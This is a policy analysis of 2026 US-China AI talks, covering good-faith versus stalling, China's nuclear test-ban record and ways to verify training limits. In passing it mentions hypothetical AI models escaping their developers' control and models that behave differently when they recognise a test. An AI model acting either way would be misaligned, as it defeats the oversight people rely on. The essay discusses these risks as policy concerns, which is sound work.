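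A trailing power might reasonably wait if it agreed with the sceptics, or expected American companies to slow down on their own. It might also wait if it doubted that the leader would keep a deal once it was years ahead. The leader could ease that doubt by delivering chips in stages, since it could not easily take them back.

The laggard also has to know that it is falling behind. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report would probably do the most to persuade Beijing that time is against it. Washington could try to show that American research is accelerating without revealing how. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a possible model. The company proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, and plans to let outside evaluators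 check such figures. Chinese officials might still dismiss the numbers as a bluff, since a leading state that wanted a quick concession would have good reason to exaggerate its speed.

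## Would a trailing AI power negotiate in good faith?

China and the United States discussed AI at three summits between May and November 2026, but agreed on nothing that would slow either country's companies. China has not yet had to choose between accepting a real limit and gaining more time, so its conduct in these talks is weak evidence of what it would do. Its record on nuclear arms control is somewhat better evidence.

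### What would a sincere China do differently?

China would be negotiating in good faith if it were willing to sign and keep some agreement that Washington could also accept. It would be stalling if it were unwilling to accept any such agreement but kept talking because the talks held off chip controls or slowed American companies. It might also sign an agreement and then cheat.

Cheating may be the more serious worry. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and, without a deal, would work at twice its old pace for a year while China kept its old pace. The US lead would grow to 21 months. If both sides agreed to work at half their old pace for that year and complied, the lead would stay at nine months. If China signed but secretly kept its old pace, the lead would shrink to three months. A Chinese government that believed these numbers would want a deal soon, whether or not it meant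 to comply. Washington would therefore learn more about China's intentions from its attitude to inspection than from its willingness to sign.

A Chinese government that thought it was catching up would have more reason to stall. The October scores put the best Chinese models about 3% behind. Officials who trusted those scores might expect better terms in a year, although later tests showed a much wider gap.

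| Event | What a sincere China would probably do | What a stalling China would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington offers a limit that takes effect immediately | Bargain over the terms, then sign | Ask for more study, or add conditions |
| Washington asks to check large data centres | Agree if its military and commercial secrets are safe | Refuse, or offer sites that matter little |
| A Chinese model causes a serious incident | Report it before others find out | Say nothing, or report what is already public |
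| Washington tightens chip controls during the talks | Protest, but continue work on safety | Lose interest, unless more talks might reverse the controls |

A China negotiating sincerely and a China stalling for time would both call for human control of AI, join a dialogue and ask for better chips. Washington therefore can't treat the request for chips as a sign of bad faith.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

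American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. In Lima that November, though, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

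The subject came up again in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

Four days before Xi's return visit in September, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, which eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) describes as an American request. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) then announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and would open a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China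 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

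On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent called their agreement on human involvement in military decisions a major achievement, but he described it in two ways. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, AsiaOne reported. A single drone strike would fall outside the second version. Udinmwen (2026) wrote nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the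 agreement would work.

The Chinese accounts differ from the American ones in several places.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue agreed in September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name both leaders accepted | A "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Military AI, November | Humans must take part in major military decisions | Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
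| International rules | Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI | Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official report of the November meeting published by China's State Council, does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version privately, or Bessent may have presented a general remark about human control as a firmer commitment. Until Beijing confirms the commitment, it would be hard to accuse China of breaking it.

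The leaders expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they would probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the leaders seem unlikely to agree on AI limits in Miami.

### Little to stall over

Talks can gain time for China by slowing American companies or by protecting Chinese ones from pressure. The 2026 talks did not slow American companies. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), and Trump did not want one. Just before his September talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

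The talks did not stop Washington from tightening chip controls affecting Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither government had announced anything about the AI dialogue that ruled this out.

Xi met Trump anyway and again urged cooperation on safety. This is slightly reassuring, because if China had wanted only chips, it would have just lost part of its reason to talk. But Xi had other reasons to meet. He was hosting a regional summit, and he wanted to discuss Taiwan and protect a trade truce. If 90% of sincere governments and 80% of stalling ones would have gone ahead in his position, an observer who had put the chance that China was sincere at 50% should raise it to only 53%.

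Trade pledges are another check on whether China keeps its promises. In September Bessent said that China was on course to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised, but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials also complained of slow deliveries of rare earths. By the American account, then, China did best on the promise that was easiest to count. This is of limited help in predicting its conduct on AI, because a missed farm purchase does China little good and shows up in customs figures within months, while a hidden training run might never be discovered.

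### What does Beijing want from the talks?

*Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that Xi's talk of "strategic stability" at the May summit seemed aimed at prolonging the trade truce and gaining "more time and strategic space". Beijing, facing economic problems at home, also hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. The argument concerns the whole US-China relationship, not only AI, but a government that wants a truce has reason to keep all its talks friendly, including those on AI.

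Xi's words give this reading some support. At the White House in September, he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). An American official could easily take this as a request for chips and access to models. But Xi made the request openly, and a state that asks for chips in return for a limit on AI is bargaining. It would be stalling only if it took the chips without intending to accept the limit.

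Bessent offered a different explanation in May, saying that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he is right, China wants rules because they would constrain the United States more than China. That motive is selfish but compatible with good faith, since states usually sign treaties they expect to benefit from. By his reasoning, China's interest would fade as it caught up, which gives Washington a reason to negotiate while its lead is large.

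China may also fear losing control of AI, whoever builds it. In March 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and Western colleagues signed a statement in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xi has repeated the general point about human control at each meeting since September. Scientists don't set Chinese policy, and Xi can call for human control without committing to anything. But if the fear is real, China has a reason to comply with a limit even when cheating would go unnoticed, because its own secret project could get out of control.

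Specialists in Washington mostly expect modest results from AI talks with China. At a Brookings Institution event in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that exchanges between experts, for example on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, could improve safety without binding either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. He also thought it mattered that the dialogue was official, because Chinese participants need approval from the top. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations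 would need.

If Lewis is right, the talks could stay vague for years without either side stalling. Even sincere governments would produce little more than dialogues and communication channels if they disagreed about the danger and could not measure each other's programmes.

Chinese state media and commentators have also been suspicious. In the summer, they said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026). Washington did so in November. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising.

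The sceptics would have a stronger complaint if the United States proposed stopping at present levels, because that would keep China in second place. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could then reasonably ask whether any limit Washington proposed was meant to preserve that lead. Beijing would probably respond by asking for a ceiling both countries could reach, or for chips in compensation, and Washington might call either demand stalling.

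### China and the nuclear test ban

China has once before joined long negotiations to limit a technology in which it was far behind. Talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests opened in Geneva in January 1994. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and the Soviet Union more than 700, and both Washington and Moscow had stopped testing. China had carried out 39 and was still testing.

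China carried out six more nuclear tests while its diplomats negotiated, two a year for three years. One came in May 1995, four days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. Outside analysts generally think Chinese engineers needed the tests to develop smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles.

In Geneva, meanwhile, China asked for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for digging canals. Other governments saw that this would ruin the ban, because nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. China dropped the demand in June 1996, two days before its second-to-last test. It held its last test on 29 July and declared a moratorium starting the next day. It had also insisted on a rule that would make inspections harder to order, but in August it accepted a compromise that required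 approval from 30 of the council's 51 members. China signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

This looks a lot like buying time. China made a demand that few others could accept, kept testing, and dropped the demand when the tests were nearly over. An earlier treaty would have prevented some or all of those six tests.

But China had said in October 1993 that it wanted a treaty by 1996 and would stop testing once one was in force, and the negotiators finished on that timetable. Other countries also caused delay. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and India objected to the final text. The talks also gave China little protection. Nobody was threatening to attack its test site, and Japan suspended most of its grant aid to China over the tests despite the talks. Without the talks, China would presumably have kept testing for longer.

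China probably had mixed motives. It wanted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but timed its signature so that its engineers could finish their work first. It then accepted a permanent disadvantage, with data from 45 tests against more than 1,000 for the United States. This counts against the claim that China will never sign a limit while it is behind. However, its position was easier than it would be in AI, because it already had working warheads, and having less test data did not make them useless.

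American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If the allegations are true, China kept the ban only while it had little need to test, which would make its signature much less reassuring. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

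In 1996 Chinese engineers could finish a series of nuclear tests and then do without more. AI development has no such end point, so if China followed its test-ban strategy in AI talks, it might keep needing one more year. It might also agree to a deal once it had nearly caught up, or once it had enough chips to stay close.

### Refusing to talk about warheads

China treats talks about the size of its nuclear arsenal differently. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted American efforts to draw it into formal negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China and the United States last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to follow up, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

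China refused to join talks because it expected no attack or sanctions for staying away, so it didn't need the protection that talks might offer. A state that wanted to stall would have joined, perhaps attending twice a year and agreeing to study definitions while it went on building missiles. China's behaviour suggests that when it wants to keep a programme free of limits and faces little pressure, it openly refuses to negotiate.

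That gives some reason to take China's interest in AI talks seriously, but it also shows what China might demand. Trump said on the morning of the Shenzhen meeting that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asks whether the United States will cut 2,000 of its own. If Beijing applied this principle to AI, it would expect the country that is ahead to slow down first, and by more. Washington is unlikely to agree, and each government could then accuse the other of proposing terms it knew would fail, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1946.

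China's position may be softening. Xi, Trump and President Putin of Russia agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though they set no limits and no timetable. Before the meeting Xi repeated that nuclear weapons should eventually be destroyed, but he left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. He may have left it out only to be polite as host. If Chinese officials omit the condition again once the dialogue starts, that would be better evidence that they are ready to negotiate while China is behind.

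### Would the leader keep its side?

China also has to ask whether the United States would negotiate in good faith. If a deal limited only the training of new models, American researchers could save up better algorithms to use after it ended. Suppose they worked at twice their old pace during a six-month limit while Chinese researchers' pace stayed the same. The American lead in models would stay at nine months until Washington left the deal, and could then jump to 15 months.

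The leader would grow stronger without breaking any rule, and the temptation to leave the deal would grow every month. Even if China were sincere, it might refuse such a deal or insist that it also cover research. Limits on research would be very hard to verify, and an American negotiator could mistake the demand for an excuse.

American policy also changes with elections. Trump abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran while Iran was complying, and the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it. American officials have been open about their reluctance to be bound on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation while Xi asked for coordination, according to EconoTimes'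 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

This kind of openness is a form of honesty, and it makes it hard to argue that Washington is stalling. But if American research is speeding up, a friendly dialogue that sets no limits suits the United States well, because it can show allies and voters that it takes the danger seriously while its lead grows. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts still saw value in the September agreements, because working groups could keep disputes from escalating. That is a real benefit, but it does not slow either programme.

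Washington could make a promise more believable by delivering chips early, or by letting China check American companies as closely as the United States wants to check Chinese ones, but it has offered neither so far.

### Tests of sincerity

The incident channel could provide the easiest test of good faith, since both governments have already agreed to it. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and Beijing reported this before American intelligence found out, it would be admitting a weakness with only safety to gain, whereas a government playing for time would prefer to keep quiet. Chan suggests starting with incidents that are already public, which is a sensible way to build habits but reveals almost nothing about intentions. Washington will also learn nothing from the channel if no serious incident occurs, or if Chinese companies hide one from their own government.

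#### Declaring data centres

Each side could give the other a list of its large data centres, with the power supply and number of chips at each. The United States could compare the Chinese list with satellite images, which show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. If China left out a large site, it would run a serious risk of being caught. In 2026 this check was possible without inspectors, at least for the biggest sites.

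A complete list of China's chips would still not show what they were being used for, and it would omit computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad unless the owners of those data centres opened their records. Even if China were negotiating in good faith, it would have good reasons to hesitate, because a count of its chips by type would show which companies had received smuggled ones, and Washington could use that information to target its next export controls. Beijing is more likely to agree if it only has to declare its data centres and their electricity use.

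#### Checking large training runs

A rule might require each country to report any training run above a certain size, such as 10²⁶ calculations. A modern American chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice a training run uses perhaps 40% of that. The chips needed to finish such a run in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) are then

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, and slower Chinese chips would need more. A site of that size is hard to hide.

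But the threshold would miss many important models. According to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶ calculations. A training run a tenth of that size needs only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts of power, so it would fit in an ordinary industrial building. As with centrifuges, better technology makes the work easier to conceal. A company could also split a run between several sites, or disguise it as answering customers' queries.

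Catching smaller runs would require evidence from the chips themselves. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the company's own account of its training. If a fraction f of the declared chips were secretly doing forbidden work, and each chip's record revealed this, a random sample of n chips would catch at least one with probability

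1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a company declared 100,000 chips and used 3,200 of them for a secret run, inspectors who examined just 100 chips would have about a 96% chance of finding one used in that run. The method does not cover chips the company never declared, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the records. The topics Bessent listed for the dialogue do not include anything like it. In 2026 the two countries could have begun to test the method together, but they could not yet have relied on it.

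#### A short matched freeze

The United States and China could test their ability to pause by stopping large training runs for 30 days. If the United States would otherwise work at twice its old pace, its nine-month lead would grow to ten months without the freeze. With the freeze, the lead would stay at nine months if both countries complied and fall to eight if China cheated. If China was falling behind, it would gain from the freeze whether or not it cheated. A sincere government and a stalling one would therefore probably both accept, so Washington should not treat acceptance as strong evidence of good faith.

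The United States would learn more from the access China allowed during the freeze. Data centres would keep serving customers after training stopped, so satellite images would show little change. The two sides could instead switch off a few large sites in each country entirely, which would cause a detectable drop in heat and power use. China could still train elsewhere, but in a one-month freeze it would gain at most a month, a loss the United States could risk to find out how China behaves. American companies would have to accept the same interruption and the same inspections. They might well refuse Chinese inspectors before China had to decide about American ones, since METR says Anthropic kept a lot out of METR's public assessment.
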